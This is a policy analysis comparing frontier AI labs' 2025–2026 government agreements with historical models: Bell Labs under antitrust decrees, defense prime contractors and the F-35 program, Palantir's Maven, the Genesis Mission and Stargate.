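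From 1955 to 1960, other companies cited each Bell patent an average of about 0.135 times a year. Based on the comparison, they would otherwise have cited it 0.115 times a year, so the increase was 17%, or around 1,000 extra citations in total. Citations by young, small companies and individual inventors rose by 32%. For everyone else, the estimated increase was 6%, too small to distinguish from no effect.

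Companies that already shared patents with the Bell System did not change how often they cited its patents, which makes it less likely that a general boom in electronics caused the increase in citations. The Bell System already sold licences before the decree, typically for 1% to 6% of the product's price, so the study measures the effect of making access free and automatic. Small companies probably gained the most because they had few patents of their own to offer in a negotiation.

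Almost none of the extra invention was in telecommunications. The operating companies still bought from Western Electric and refused to connect telephones made by anyone else, so a rival could now legally copy a Bell telephone but had few buyers for it. Barnes was right about telephones, but more than half of Bell's patents were mainly useful in other industries, where its control of the telephone network did not matter.

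The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. *Antitrust, Patents, and Cumulative Innovation*, an earlier version of the study, put the increase in citations at 7%. In the published version, Watzinger and colleagues (2020) still found a lasting increase, but only outside telecommunications. Citations are also an imperfect measure, partly because patent examiners add some of them.

### The breakup

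By the 1960s, new companies that wanted to sell telephones and long-distance calls complained that the Bell System was shutting them out. The Justice Department sued again in 1974, accusing the local operating companies of refusing to connect rivals' equipment and long-distance services and of steering most of their purchases to Western Electric.

The Defense Department again argued for leaving the system whole, and others in the Reagan administration wanted to settle. William Baxter, who was in charge of the case, refused to give way. He believed that regulation encouraged monopoly. When officials fix the price of local calls, a phone company cannot earn more from them, so it has a reason to use its control of local lines to win business in markets where prices are less restricted.

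AT&T agreed in January 1982 to a breakup that took effect on January 1, 1984. Seven new regional companies took over local service. They had to give every long-distance company equal access to their lines and could not manufacture equipment. AT&T kept its long-distance business, Western Electric and most of Bell Labs, and the settlement freed it from the 1956 ban on entering other industries. Western Electric's share of the local companies' equipment purchases fell from 92% in 1982 to 58% in 1986.

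Many people feared for Bell Labs after the breakup because it could no longer count on money from local telephone bills. Watzinger and Schnitzer (2022), in *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation*, compared patents in the Bell System's fields with patents in similar fields where it had not been active. Patenting by American inventors in the Bell System's fields rose by 19%, or 1,065 patents a year, with a plausible range of 7% to 31%. The Bell companies' own patents fell by about 24%, or 107 a year, but the number of their most important patents did not fall.

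This is good evidence that the monopoly had been holding back other inventors, but weaker evidence about basic science, which often produces no patents and can take decades to become useful. The main estimates stop in 1990, six years before AT&T gave up most of Bell Labs in the 1996 spin-off of its equipment business as Lucent.

### Monopoly money or the duty to share?

People who admire Bell Labs disagree about why it was so useful to the country. One explanation is that a secure monopoly could pay scientists for years without asking for a product, and was large enough to use unexpected results. The dates support this, because Bell Labs invented the transistor before the 1949 lawsuit, and licensing rules could spread the invention only once it existed.

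The other explanation is that the government made AT&T share its inventions. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, said the 1949 lawsuit let an independent American semiconductor industry get started, because it led Bell Labs to license the transistor freely. The economists Peter Grindley and David Teece suggested that AT&T's licensing policy may have created more wealth than the Marshall Plan, the American aid program for rebuilding Europe after World War II. Gilbert (2019) notes that others credit the decree with the success of Unix. AT&T could not enter the computer business, so it had little reason to keep Unix to itself.

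Monopoly revenue helps explain why Bell Labs invented so much, and the duty to license helps explain why other companies made so much use of its inventions. The evidence for the licensing explanation is stronger because the matched patents provide a comparison, while there is no similar Bell System without a monopoly to show how much its scientists would have invented.

Compulsory licensing can discourage research, since a company may not want to pay for inventions that its rivals will get for free. The Bell System had less to fear because telephone customers covered its research costs and the 1956 decree kept it out of the industries where most of the new inventors were working. Even so, it shifted more of its research toward telecommunications after the decree. A company that had to recover its research costs in a competitive market would probably react more strongly.

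Telephone customers paid for Bell Labs discoveries that benefited computer makers and electronics companies. This was in effect a small tax, though no legislature had passed it and the customers had no vote on it.

### Proposals to regulate AI like a utility

Jacobin's *Treat AI Like a Public Utility* (2025) compares foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other products rely on, to electrical infrastructure. Bryson's *Are AI companies and digital platforms etc new utilities?* (2026) answers yes. Bryson argues that national antitrust law was more or less adequate until about 1980, but that the new utilities operate across borders and need treaties to regulate them. The treaties would not have to include every country, so a few governments could not block them.

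The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a university policy group, makes a more detailed proposal in *The National Security Case for Public AI*. The government would build some AI of its own and impose "public utility-style regulation" on private companies. Chip makers, cloud providers and model developers might have to be separate businesses, as the law once kept railroads out of the coal business so that they could not favor their own mines. Infrastructure providers would have to serve all customers on equal terms.

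These rules resemble the 1982 breakup more than the formula for telephone bills. They would deal with a problem the 1956 decree did not address, in which a company controls something its rivals need to reach customers.

Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist who published a long critique of the Vanderbilt paper, objects that AI is one of the most competitive industries ever. Regulators could promise the Bell System a return because its customers had nowhere else to go. If they promised one AI lab an 8% return and its prices rose, its customers could switch to another lab. Lockwood also asks which layer of the industry is supposed to be the monopoly. Competition is a strong objection to regulating model prices, but a weaker one to equal-access rules, which could be limited to a layer that a few companies dominate, such as advanced chips.

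Lockwood's other main objection is that a utility is tied to the place where its customers live, whereas AI companies face global competition and could do their work in countries with lighter rules. Moving abroad would not necessarily put a company beyond American law, since the government could still set conditions for selling in the United States.

Regulators would also struggle to define what they were pricing. A telephone commission could divide costs by the number of customers or calls, which changed slowly. An AI lab sells both quick answers from a small model and long pieces of work by agents that may run for hours, and its products may be quite different in a year. Knowledge Problem says that rate-of-return regulation works tolerably well when demand grows in small, predictable steps. An AI regulator would have to decide how many years a chip will remain useful, and a wrong guess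 would leave customers paying for obsolete machines. A lab would also have the usual incentive to overinvest, since it could raise its permitted profit by building data centers it did not need.

Defenders of the Bell System argued that weakening it would harm national defense. Glickman, Kak and Myers West compare this to AI companies' claim that limits on their power threaten the race with China, and reply that promoting national monopolies does not necessarily make a country more competitive or innovative. The results of the 1984 breakup support this view, though Bell Labs' earlier record shows that a monopoly can also do a great deal of useful research.

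Price regulation would leave the most important decisions about AI with the companies. The telephone commissions never decided what Bell Labs should invent or whether an invention was safe to release. New Project Media's *Google white paper outlines regulatory path for AI energy infrastructure* describes Google's proposal for something closer to a safety regulator, which, unlike the telephone commissions, would examine the technology itself. An organization under federal oversight would set security and safety standards for frontier models and check that companies met them before releasing their most advanced models in the United States. Google's examples are the bodies that oversee the reliability of the power grid and the conduct of stockbrokers, both funded by the industries they supervise.

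## How does the government control the defense prime contractors?

Shareholders own Lockheed Martin and Boeing, as they owned AT&T, but no commission sets the prices of their weapons. The government controls these companies mainly as their customer. It decides what it wants, pays for development and tests the result, and other buyers often need its permission to purchase the product.

### From requirement to repair

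A major weapon begins with a requirement, a military service's description of what an aircraft or ship must be able to do. Companies propose designs and the Pentagon picks one. Sometimes it first pays two companies to build competing prototypes, as it did before choosing Lockheed Martin's F-35 fighter over a Boeing design in 2001. The Pentagon then usually repays the winner's costs during development, tests the weapon and buys it in batches. Sustainment, which means repairs, spare parts and upgrades, lasts for decades and usually costs more than all the earlier stages combined.

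Once the Air Force has a fighter, the manufacturer has no say in its missions. The company also has few other buyers. It needs a State Department licence to export weapons directly, and the government itself sells many advanced weapons to foreign buyers. The Department of Defense's *State of Competition within the Defense Industrial Base* (2022) says the department is frequently the only customer for a product.

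Economists call a market with one buyer a monopsony. The Pentagon has much less power over technology companies with millions of other customers. Lauren Dailey, a former procurement specialist at the Pentagon's Silicon Valley office, said in 2021 that the department was not "even an important minority buyer" there, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reports.

A company also needs a facility clearance before its staff can see classified information. Officials check whether foreigners own or influence the company, and its senior managers must usually hold clearances themselves. Without its clearance, a prime contractor would lose much of its business.

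The government can end almost any contract for its own convenience. It then pays for the work done, plus a reasonable profit on it, but not the profit the contractor expected on the rest. If the contractor has failed to perform, the government can terminate for default and try to recover money. Defense Secretary Dick Cheney did this with the Navy's A-12 attack aircraft in January 1991, and the two contractors fought the decision in court until 2014.

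### Sharing an overrun

Once a design is fairly stable, the Pentagon often uses a fixed-price incentive contract. It sets the profit by the same formula as the fee on a cost-plus-incentive-fee contract, but it also has a price ceiling:

price = actual cost + profit, up to the ceiling

Suppose the two sides agree on a target cost of $100 million, a target profit of $10 million and a ceiling of $122 million. The contractor keeps 40% of any saving and bears 40% of any overrun, and the government takes the other 60%.

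| Actual cost | Contractor's profit | Government pays |
|---|---|---|
| $90 million | $14 million | $104 million |
| $100 million | $10 million | $110 million |
| $110 million | $6 million | $116 million |
| $120 million | $2 million | $122 million |
| $130 million | −$8 million | $122 million |

The contractor pays 40 cents of each extra dollar of cost until the total cost reaches $120 million. Beyond that, the price has reached its ceiling, and the contractor pays the whole dollar.

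The formula works only if the target cost is an honest estimate. If a contractor expects a job to cost $90 million but persuades officials that it will cost $100 million, it can do the work for $90 million and collect an extra $4 million for efficiency without beating its own estimate. Several of the government's other controls exist to prevent this.

### Checking the contractor's figures

When a company negotiates a large contract without competition, it must normally give officials the data behind its estimate, such as suppliers' quotes and past labor hours, and certify that the data is accurate, complete and current. If the company held something back, the government can reduce the price afterward. The law requiring this is still widely known as TINA, from its old name, the Truth in Negotiations Act.

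A company with both a fixed-price contract and a cost-reimbursement contract has an incentive to charge as much shared overhead as possible to the second, where the government will repay it. Cost accounting standards address this by requiring the company to assign similar costs in the same way on every contract. The Defense Contract Audit Agency examines the books, and the Defense Contract Management Agency checks progress and quality at the factories.

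The government limits some profits directly. By law, the fee on a cost-plus-fixed-fee contract generally cannot exceed 10% of the estimated cost, or 15% for research and development. On other negotiated contracts, officials follow guidelines that allow more profit when the contractor takes more risk or invests in its own facilities. Unlike AT&T's regulators, these officials negotiate contract by contract and do not cap the company's overall return.

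Congress exempted commercial products from the certified cost data requirements and the accounting standards in the 1990s, on the theory that a competitive market already keeps their prices reasonable. That makes sense for office software, but less so for a product that a company calls commercial and sells almost entirely to the military.

### Who paid for the design?

The Pentagon can own an aircraft without having the right to give its drawings to another manufacturer. Its data rights depend mostly on who paid to develop the part or software:

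| Who paid for development | What the government can usually do with the data |
|---|---|
| Government alone | Use it and share it freely, including with rival companies |
| Government and company | Use it and share it for government purposes, including new competitions |
| Company alone | Use it internally, but rarely give it to a competitor |
| Company, for a commercial software product | Whatever the company's licence allows |

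The government gets unlimited rights to the data it needs for operation, maintenance, installation and training, whoever paid for the design. But this excludes detailed manufacturing data, which repair crews sometimes need. Companies can also charge part of their own research to the Pentagon as overhead, and the rules still treat that research as privately funded, so the government may help pay for a technology and get only narrow rights to it.

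A single privately funded component can limit the government's ability to share the design of a much larger system. If the government paid for most of a vehicle but the manufacturer paid for its transmission, officials may be unable to give another company a complete set of drawings. The Department of Defense calls this "Swiss cheese" data rights.

The government gets better terms if it asks while companies are still competing. For a new gun on the Army's Stryker armored vehicle, officials gave higher ratings to bidders that offered more data rights, and they got a comprehensive set of data. They had tried and failed to get unlimited data rights for the vehicle itself. In 2024 the Army had to give the vehicle's manufacturer a support contract without competition, worth about $534 million over five years, according to GAO's *Weapon System Sustainment* (2025).

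### The F-35

The Pentagon used to prefer having contractors maintain its weapons, so it often bought little technical data. On the F-35, government mechanics now cannot repair some serious corrosion without help from contractors, and there are not enough contractors to do the work quickly. Program staff must use contractors' computer systems to see the latest technical data.

In 2014, GAO told the Pentagon to work out which F-35 data it owned, which it still needed and how much the missing data would cost. The program published a strategy for this in July 2025, but GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2026) found in June that the Pentagon still had not fully carried out the recommendation. Buying the data now is difficult because Lockheed Martin and its suppliers face no competition. Officials had earlier told GAO that high prices and slow negotiations stopped many maintenance projects before they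 began.

The government owns the F-35's spare parts until they are installed on an aircraft. But contractors manage much of the stock, and the government has no complete record of how many parts it has bought or where they all are. Having to rely on contractors for this information limits the control that ownership gives it.

The program also shows how a financial incentive can fail. Lockheed Martin could earn extra fees if enough aircraft were fully mission capable, meaning able to perform all their assigned missions. But the contracts set the thresholds well below what the military services required. Program officials gave several reasons for the low thresholds, including that the company had "a lot of leverage in negotiations."

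Each quarter, the two sides also adjusted the results for problems outside the company's control, such as maintenance that a military service had put off. From 2020 to 2023, these adjustments moved Lockheed Martin into a higher payment band in 19 of 39 performance periods. It received more than $55 million for this measure, when it would have received an estimated $30 million without the adjustments. The adjustments appeared to follow the contract, but readiness generally stagnated or got worse.

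In December 2025 the Pentagon's inspector general criticized the 2024 F-35 support contract because it set no measurable requirement for aircraft readiness. The aircraft were unavailable to fly half the time in 2024, but the Pentagon had paid Lockheed Martin $1.7 billion under the contract by July 2025, according to Asianet Newsable's *Pentagon blames Lockheed Martin for F-35's lack of availability*. The inspector general wanted contracts to include measures that supported the military services' requirements. Pentagon officials disagreed, arguing that the measures in the newer contract were suitable and that changing it would take lengthy negotiations.

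In fiscal year 2025, only about one F-35 in four was fully mission capable at any given time, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *GAO Report*. The missing data are one cause, but the military services also bought too few spare parts for years, and some suppliers cannot make parts fast enough. The program office estimates that its plan to improve readiness will need $13.7 billion through fiscal year 2031.

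### Who owns Maven?

The Pentagon depends in a similar way on the data company Palantir for Maven Smart System, one of its main AI systems. The system collects information from satellites, drones and other sources on one map, where staff can identify a target, choose a weapon and order a strike. It grew out of Project Maven, a military AI program that began in 2017. Palantir became the main industry partner after Google left in 2018.

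*The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) reports that the public helped pay for Maven Smart System, but Palantir owns it and licenses it to the military. This seems to contradict the rule that the government gets broad rights to what it pays for, but Palantir probably built the system on software it already owned. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* quotes a company document saying that the system "is powered by the Palantir Platform." The government may have broad rights to some of the additions but still be unable to run them without that platform.

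The military has become more dependent on Maven Smart System. CSIS reports that the system helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran. Every regional combatant command uses it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). In March 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that it become a program of record, a formally approved program with its own place in the budget. The Pentagon requested $2.3 billion for Maven and a related battle management system for fiscal year 2027.

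Stable funding helps commanders plan, but it also shows Palantir that the Pentagon does not intend to leave. If the department wanted another company to take over, it would need Palantir's cooperation or a replacement for the platform. The military could move its data to a new system, but staff would have to rebuild the connections and learn new software. Toh and Mullins want the government to rebuild its own ability to develop and maintain such systems, especially the data systems, while still buying some commercial technology. They accept that this would cost more at first.

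Under the data rights rules, a frontier lab would be in a stronger position than Lockheed Martin because the lab paid for its main product itself. The Pentagon funded the F-35's development and could have bargained for more of the data before choosing Lockheed.

### From 51 companies to five

The Pentagon helped reduce its own choice of suppliers. At a 1993 dinner that became known as the "Last Supper," William Perry, then the deputy defense secretary, warned defense executives of lasting budget cuts. The department also let merging companies charge some of their restructuring costs to defense contracts, because it expected combined companies to cost less to support than half-empty factories.

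The Department of Defense says that the number of aerospace and defense prime contractors fell from 51 to five during the 1990s. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists has a chart that begins with more than 75 firms, so the starting figure depends on which companies count. Figures for particular weapons are more useful, because a shipbuilder cannot easily bid for a missile:

| Type of weapon | American suppliers in 1990 | In 2020 |
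|---|---|---|
| Tactical missiles | 13 | 3 |
| Fixed-wing aircraft | 8 | 3 |
| Surface ships | 8 | 2 |
| Satellites | 8 | 4 |
| Tracked combat vehicles | 3 | 1 |

The mergers had other causes besides budget cuts. New programs are rare, so a company that loses a competition may have to keep its designers on staff for years before the next one. Low interest rates also made it cheaper to buy a rival.

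The Pentagon now awards only 15% to 40% of its spending on major weapons and related equipment through competition, compared with a little over half of its contract spending overall. The share is low largely because weapons programs last so long. After two companies compete to design a fighter, usually only the winner can build it.

The evidence that consolidation has made weapons much more expensive is weak. According to the department's report, studies have not found a strong link between consolidation and the prices of weapons programs. The economists Rodrigo Carril and Mark Duggan found in 2020 that mergers led to less competition and more cost-reimbursement contracts, but not to significantly higher costs for large weapons. They inferred that the government's power as a buyer had restrained the companies.

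However, prices are only part of bargaining power. Lockheed Martin could negotiate low thresholds for earning its F-35 fees, and the Pentagon could not threaten to buy the same aircraft elsewhere. The company also needs the government, since it cannot sell the F-35 to anyone without its permission. Each side can badly hurt the other, which is probably why both usually keep negotiating.

The government can stop further mergers. Lockheed Martin abandoned its purchase of Aerojet Rocketdyne, a maker of missile engines, in February 2022 after the Federal Trade Commission sued to block it. Rival missile companies needed those engines, and officials feared that Lockheed Martin could withhold them or learn its rivals' plans.

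### Fraud and harm

A contractor that knowingly overcharges the government can owe three times the loss, plus penalties, under the False Claims Act of 1863. Anyone who knows of the fraud can sue on the government's behalf and usually keeps 15% to 30% of the money recovered. This gives employees a reason to report fraud that auditors might never find. In 2024 Raytheon agreed to pay $428 million to settle allegations that it had given false cost data in contract negotiations and billed twice for some work.

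The Act punishes dishonesty, so it is little help when a company performs poorly under a generous contract. The government can also bar a dishonest company from new contracts, but that threat is less convincing when the company is the only maker of a weapon.

The Pentagon's inspector general can demand documents and investigate both officials and contractors. The office reports to Congress as well as to the Defense Secretary, which gives it some independence, but it cannot force the department to accept its advice. In practice, the President can also fire the inspector general at will. In January 2025, President Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general and more than a dozen other inspectors general without giving Congress the notice that the law requires.

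People injured by a weapon have a harder time winning damages. In 1983 David Boyle, a Marine helicopter copilot, survived the impact of a crash off the coast of Virginia but could not get out and drowned. His father sued the manufacturer, Sikorsky, arguing in part that the escape hatch opened outward, so water pressure held it shut. A jury awarded him $725,000.

The case reached the Supreme Court as *Boyle v. United Technologies*, named after Sikorsky's parent company. In 1988 the Court decided by five votes to four that a military contractor is not liable for a design defect if it meets three conditions:

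- The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
- The equipment conformed to them.
- The contractor warned the government about any dangers that it knew of and the government did not.

The majority reasoned that the government's choices about military design were generally protected from lawsuits, and that if contractors had to pay for those choices, they would raise their prices and pass the cost on to the government. Justice William Brennan dissented, arguing that Congress had considered protecting contractors and had not done so, and that the Court should not do it instead. Members of the armed forces generally cannot sue the government for injuries in service either, so a family like Boyle's may have nobody to sue.

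The Boyle defense is narrower than DuPont's indemnity at Hanford, which covered even the company's own mistakes. A contractor loses the defense if it departs from the design or hides a danger, so it has a reason to tell officials about risks, although it need not tell the public.

The Court also gave the example of an official who orders standard helicopters by model number. In that case the government has made no real decision about the hatch, and the manufacturer can be liable for it. A lab that sells the Pentagon its ordinary AI model would probably have trouble using the defense for the same reason. It would have a better argument if officials had specified the feature that caused the harm.

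### The changes of 2025 and 2026

Supporters of faster procurement think these controls have driven away the companies the military most needs. Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, blames the consolidation of the 1990s for separating defense from commercial innovation. He also argues that competition with China makes speed essential. A startup may run out of money between a successful prototype and a production contract.

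Older programs give this argument some support. Despite the audits and reviews, the F-35's latest upgrade is over $6 billion above its original cost estimate and at least five years late, according to GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2025). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said in November 2025, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." He meant accepting more failed purchases so troops would face less danger from outdated equipment.

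Hegseth abolished the system through which the Pentagon reviewed detailed requirements for new weapons. He also gave preference to "other transaction" agreements, which avoid many of the ordinary controls, for buying software. In May 2025 he ordered the office that oversees realistic testing of weapons cut from 94 people to 46.

Congress loosened the cost rules in the annual defense act that President Trump signed on December 18, 2025. For contracts signed after June 30, 2026, companies need to certify their cost data only on those above $10 million, up from $2.5 million, according to Inside Government Contracts' *The $10 Million TINA Threshold Is Now in Effect* (2026). The act also raises the threshold for applying cost accounting standards from $2.5 million to $35 million. Full coverage by the standards starts at $100 million, up from $50 million, according to Taft's *FY26 NDAA*.

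These higher thresholds make little difference to a $500 million missile contract, which still exceeds all of them. The act's exemption for "nontraditional" defense contractors could matter more. According to the law firm Haynes Boone, these companies are exempt from certifying cost data and from the rules on which costs are allowable. A company qualifies if it has had no contract under full cost accounting coverage for at least a year, regardless of the size of the purchase, so a rich technology company can qualify as easily as a startup.

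In *How Acquisition Reform Could Make Military AI More Expensive and Less Safe*, Gledhill criticized an earlier version of the act for weakening cost disclosure and testing requirements. Gledhill argues that officials need cost data to negotiate a fair price and tests to find out whether a product works as its seller promises. Weakening these requirements is a serious problem for military AI because a product may have no comparable commercial price and its buyers may have little experience of how it fails.

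The government lacked technical data on the F-35 and an accurate list of its own parts, so the program's problems do not show that contractors had to disclose too much. Less paperwork might attract more companies, and more competition would help lower prices. But once the Pentagon depends on one of those companies, it will need the information it agreed not to collect.

While Congress was reducing these controls, President Trump added a different kind. On January 7, 2026, he issued an order, *Prioritizing the Warfighter in Defense Contracting* (Federal Register, 2026), against share buybacks and dividends by contractors that perform poorly. In a buyback, a company buys its own shares, which usually benefits the remaining shareholders.

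The order directs the Defense Secretary to identify contractors that pay their shareholders while delivering late, investing too little or giving government work too low a priority. A contractor then has 15 days to offer a plan approved by its board. If the Secretary is not satisfied, he can use the contract's remedies or the Defense Production Act. Future contracts are to ban buybacks and dividends during periods of poor performance and tie executives' bonuses to delivery and production. They are also to let the Secretary freeze executives' base salaries, apart from increases for inflation.

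This controls more of a company's affairs than the older profit rules, which limited what the government paid but not how the company spent its profit. It could push contractors to build factories before they are certain of orders. But Reed Smith, another law firm, points out that the order does not define key terms or say how to measure poor performance. The order may also discourage some companies from defense work, and the Secretary has enough discretion to treat two similar companies differently. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a restriction on buybacks as part of the next defense bill (Jamison, 2026, *Senate Panel Advances NDAA Measure Restricting Defense Contractor Stock Buybacks*).

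In July, another order made it harder for contractors to get permission to buy critical minerals and other materials from prohibited foreign suppliers (Renshaw, 2026, *New executive order tightens defense supply chain waiver rules*).

In November the White House began controlling what contractors tell Congress. Contractors must report requests from Congress and withhold information that the administration considers privileged, or risk losing their contracts, according to *White House sets limits on contractors' contacts with Congress* (Wakeman, 2026). A company that depends on the Pentagon for most of its income can hardly take that risk. The order therefore gives the executive branch more control over its contractors and makes it harder for Congress to hold either of them accountable. *Trump's contractor gag order is an affront to Congressional oversight* (Tillipman, 2026) objects that both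 contractors and the public would suffer.

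## Which older model do the 2025 agreements most resemble?

The 2025 Pentagon agreements are closer to an ordinary commercial purchase than to any of the four older models, because the frontier labs mostly gave the Pentagon access to products they already owned and were selling. The labs also have many large customers besides the government, whereas weapons companies have few, which is why the White House can restrict what those companies tell Congress. The Genesis Mission has more in common with the national laboratories, and Stargate is a private investment that the President announced.

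| | DuPont at Hanford | FFRDCs | Bell Labs | Prime contractors | Pentagon AI agreements | Genesis Mission | Stargate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ownership** | Government owned plant, plutonium and patents | Government owns most Energy Department sites; others vary | AT&T, with a duty to license patents from 1956 | Company owns its business; government owns the weapon | Lab owns the model; government may use it | Government owns the laboratories; companies keep their existing models | Private investors |
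| **Direction** | Army set the goal; DuPont engineered the plant | Federal sponsor sets objectives | The company | Pentagon sets requirements | Lab designs the model; Pentagon chooses military uses to develop | Energy Department sets goals; partners negotiate projects | OpenAI runs operations |
| **Money** | Government repaid costs plus $1 | Mostly the sponsor | Telephone customers | Mostly government; shareholders profit | Mostly investors and other customers | Public funds and company contributions | Investors and lenders |
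| **Risk** | Government, including accidents | Mostly government | Mostly telephone customers | Shared by contract | Lab bears overruns; liability for harm unclear | Recipient indemnifies government | Investors and lenders |
| **Inspection** | Army and Chicago scientists | Sponsor and federal auditors | Regulators saw accounts, not research plans | Auditors and weapons testers | Labs report on performance; few cost checks | Department and federal auditors | No special federal inspector |

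The Genesis entries on risk and inspection follow the Energy Department's sample agreements, and a signed agreement could differ.

### Ownership and direction

The government owned Hanford and its plutonium, and it owns the F-35s it buys. Under the Pentagon's AI agreements, it can use a model that the lab still owns. AT&T likewise owned Bell Labs and its inventions, but the 1956 consent decree forced it to license its patents, and the frontier labs are under no comparable decree.

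According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October in preparation for selling shares to the public, the company's seven founders will jointly hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, can elect and remove a majority of the directors. The government has none of this voting power, and the Energy Department cannot replace Anthropic's managers by hiring another contractor, as it can at Los Alamos.

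Control over the work is more divided. The Pentagon chooses which military prototypes it wants, much as it does with a weapons company, but no military service wrote a requirement for Claude or Grok. The labs decide what the underlying models should be able to do and when to train and release the next one, and those decisions matter more than the choice of prototypes.

The Energy Department has more say in the Genesis Mission than the government has in Stargate, where OpenAI and its partners make the main decisions. The department owns the laboratories, many of the supercomputers and the scientific data, so a company that wants to work with them has to fit its project to the department's goals.

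### How much the labs depend on the government

Dubach, in *When AI Labs Become Defense Contractors*, compares how much of their revenue companies get from government or defense work:

| Company | Share of revenue |
|---|---|
| Lockheed Martin | 92.5% |
| RTX | 55% |
| Palantir | 53.7% |
| Boeing | 35.8% |
| OpenAI | 5% |
| Anthropic | 2% |

The figures for OpenAI and Anthropic are estimates from early 2026, when neither company published its accounts. Anthropic's statements in court suggest that its figure is about right. After the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk, its head of public sector, Thiyagu Ramasamy, expected it to immediately lose more than $150 million in annual recurring revenue, according to The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales*. That was roughly 1% of Anthropic's total revenue, which was then running at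 about $14 billion a year.

Anthropic also told the court that hundreds of millions of dollars of its 2026 revenue might be at risk from Defense Department work alone. Its revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of the year (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*) and $16.8 billion in the third quarter (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). Even $900 million would be less than 3% of those nine months' revenue.

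The Pentagon also has some indirect influence over Anthropic, which feared losing 50% to 100% of its revenue from defense contractors and other companies that depend on the department. But Anthropic's largest customers are outside this group, and two of them supplied nearly a quarter of its 2025 revenue of almost $4.6 billion, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (2026). Losing either would probably have hurt Anthropic more than losing the Pentagon as a customer.

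The $200 million ceilings also look small beside the labs' costs. Anthropic described its award as a two-year agreement. The company spent $7.33 billion on computing and infrastructure in 2025, according to Kanchwala's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals $42 Billion Loss & $518 Billion Spending Plan*. At that rate, the full $200 million would pay for about ten days, and the $2 million the Pentagon committed at signing would pay for less than two and a half hours.

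OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion in 2025, according to accounts reported in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. The ceiling on its Pentagon agreement would cover about two days of those costs. OpenAI paid close to half of the $34 billion to Microsoft, its largest supplier of computing power, which is around 80 times the ceiling.

### Risk and inspection

The Pentagon's prototype agreements pay fixed amounts, so a lab that spends more absorbs the loss. The labs' investors have already accepted far larger losses to develop the models. Taxpayers covered such losses at Hanford, and telephone customers covered them at Bell Labs.

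Anthropic warns investors that even the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the damage from a catastrophic AI incident (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). General Groves reached a similar conclusion about insuring Hanford. DuPont would not work there without a government indemnity, but the labs built and widely sold their models without a publicly known one.

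The government also gets less information from AI labs than from weapons companies. Tillipman argues in Washington Technology that the government's buying methods make it hard for vendors to enforce limits on use and for officials to secure audit rights, data protections and safeguards against dependence on one supplier. The Genesis Mission's sample agreements are stricter, allowing site visits and audits much like the government's supervision of its research centers.

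### Where the older models fit

The 2025 agreements differ from the Hanford contract because the government could keep Hanford running after DuPont left, while an AI lab that leaves keeps the rights to its models and can continue selling them to everyone else. People who compare the agreements to Hanford can point to a few companies with rare expertise and a technology that might be extremely dangerous. The executive order that created the Genesis Mission also calls it "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project."

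The labs do some of an FFRDC's work when they advise the Pentagon on its AI strategy and forecast what future models will be able to do. But they also sell the product they advise on, which an FFRDC is not allowed to do.

Of the four older models, Bell Labs most resembles the AI labs as a business. Commercial customers funded its research, its owners chose what to study, and the government bought particular pieces of work from it. The most important difference is that AT&T had a monopoly, which gave it a secure return that no frontier lab has.

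The prime contractors are the best guide to the labs' military work. A successful prototype can lead to production without a new competition. Classified work also requires cleared staff, and Dubach puts the average time to process a clearance at 243 days. Once a lab has cleared staff, secure facilities and a model inside military systems, it would be difficult for a competitor to replace that lab. But prime contractors get a large part of their income from the government, and in 2025 the labs did not.

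None of the four closely matches the Genesis Mission. A better precedent for its consortium is SEMATECH, a research partnership founded in 1987 to help American chipmakers catch up with Japan. The Hamiltonian Journal's *Arsenal of Democratic Cognition* explains that 14 companies and the Defense Department each paid half of its $200 million annual budget. The members set the research agenda, but the partnership could not sell chips. Over its life, the companies contributed $863 million and the government about $870 million.

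Like SEMATECH, the Genesis consortium brings rivals together for shared research, and its members have pledged a sum similar to SEMATECH's budget. The pledges include computing credits and services, so the two sums are only loosely comparable. The Energy Department has more control over the consortium's agenda than the Pentagon had over SEMATECH's.

Benson Pham argues in the *Hamiltonian Journal* that the Genesis Mission relies too heavily on government laboratories and has no way to coordinate the industrial expansion that AI needs. He proposes a separate consortium with matched public and private money, a board on which companies hold a majority, and a vote in Congress every five years on whether to continue. The consortium would help with power supplies and shared research, but each company would still control its own models.

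Stargate has even less in common with the older models. Like the Bell System, it is privately owned infrastructure on a national scale. But AT&T had regulated prices and a duty to serve everyone in its territory. Stargate's owners are building data centers for one company and have no promised return.

### Renting a commercial product

A fifth candidate is the ordinary commercial supplier, such as a company that rents office software to an agency. The supplier owns the product, pays to develop it and decides when to change it.

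The government gets much of its AI through existing contracts. When a model is added to software an agency already rents, as with Microsoft Copilot, the terms of the older agreement usually apply. When an agency orders through the GSA's standing contracts, it gets the terms GSA negotiated and has little authority to change them.

The government may not have an agreement with the lab. Figma, a design software company, built AI features on Claude for products it sells to federal agencies. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Spat With US Emerges as Risk Factor for Figma, Others* (2026) reports that Figma warned it might lose government sales if the designation stayed in force and it could not find a suitable replacement for Claude.

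The dollar deals with GSA fit this model almost perfectly, apart from the price. The larger Pentagon agreements fit less well, because an office software company does not normally promise to build prototypes for "warfighting," send staff to tabletop exercises or tell the military how its rivals' next products might change a war. The two sides also negotiated these terms under other transaction agreements, so the government did not have to accept the vendor's standard terms.

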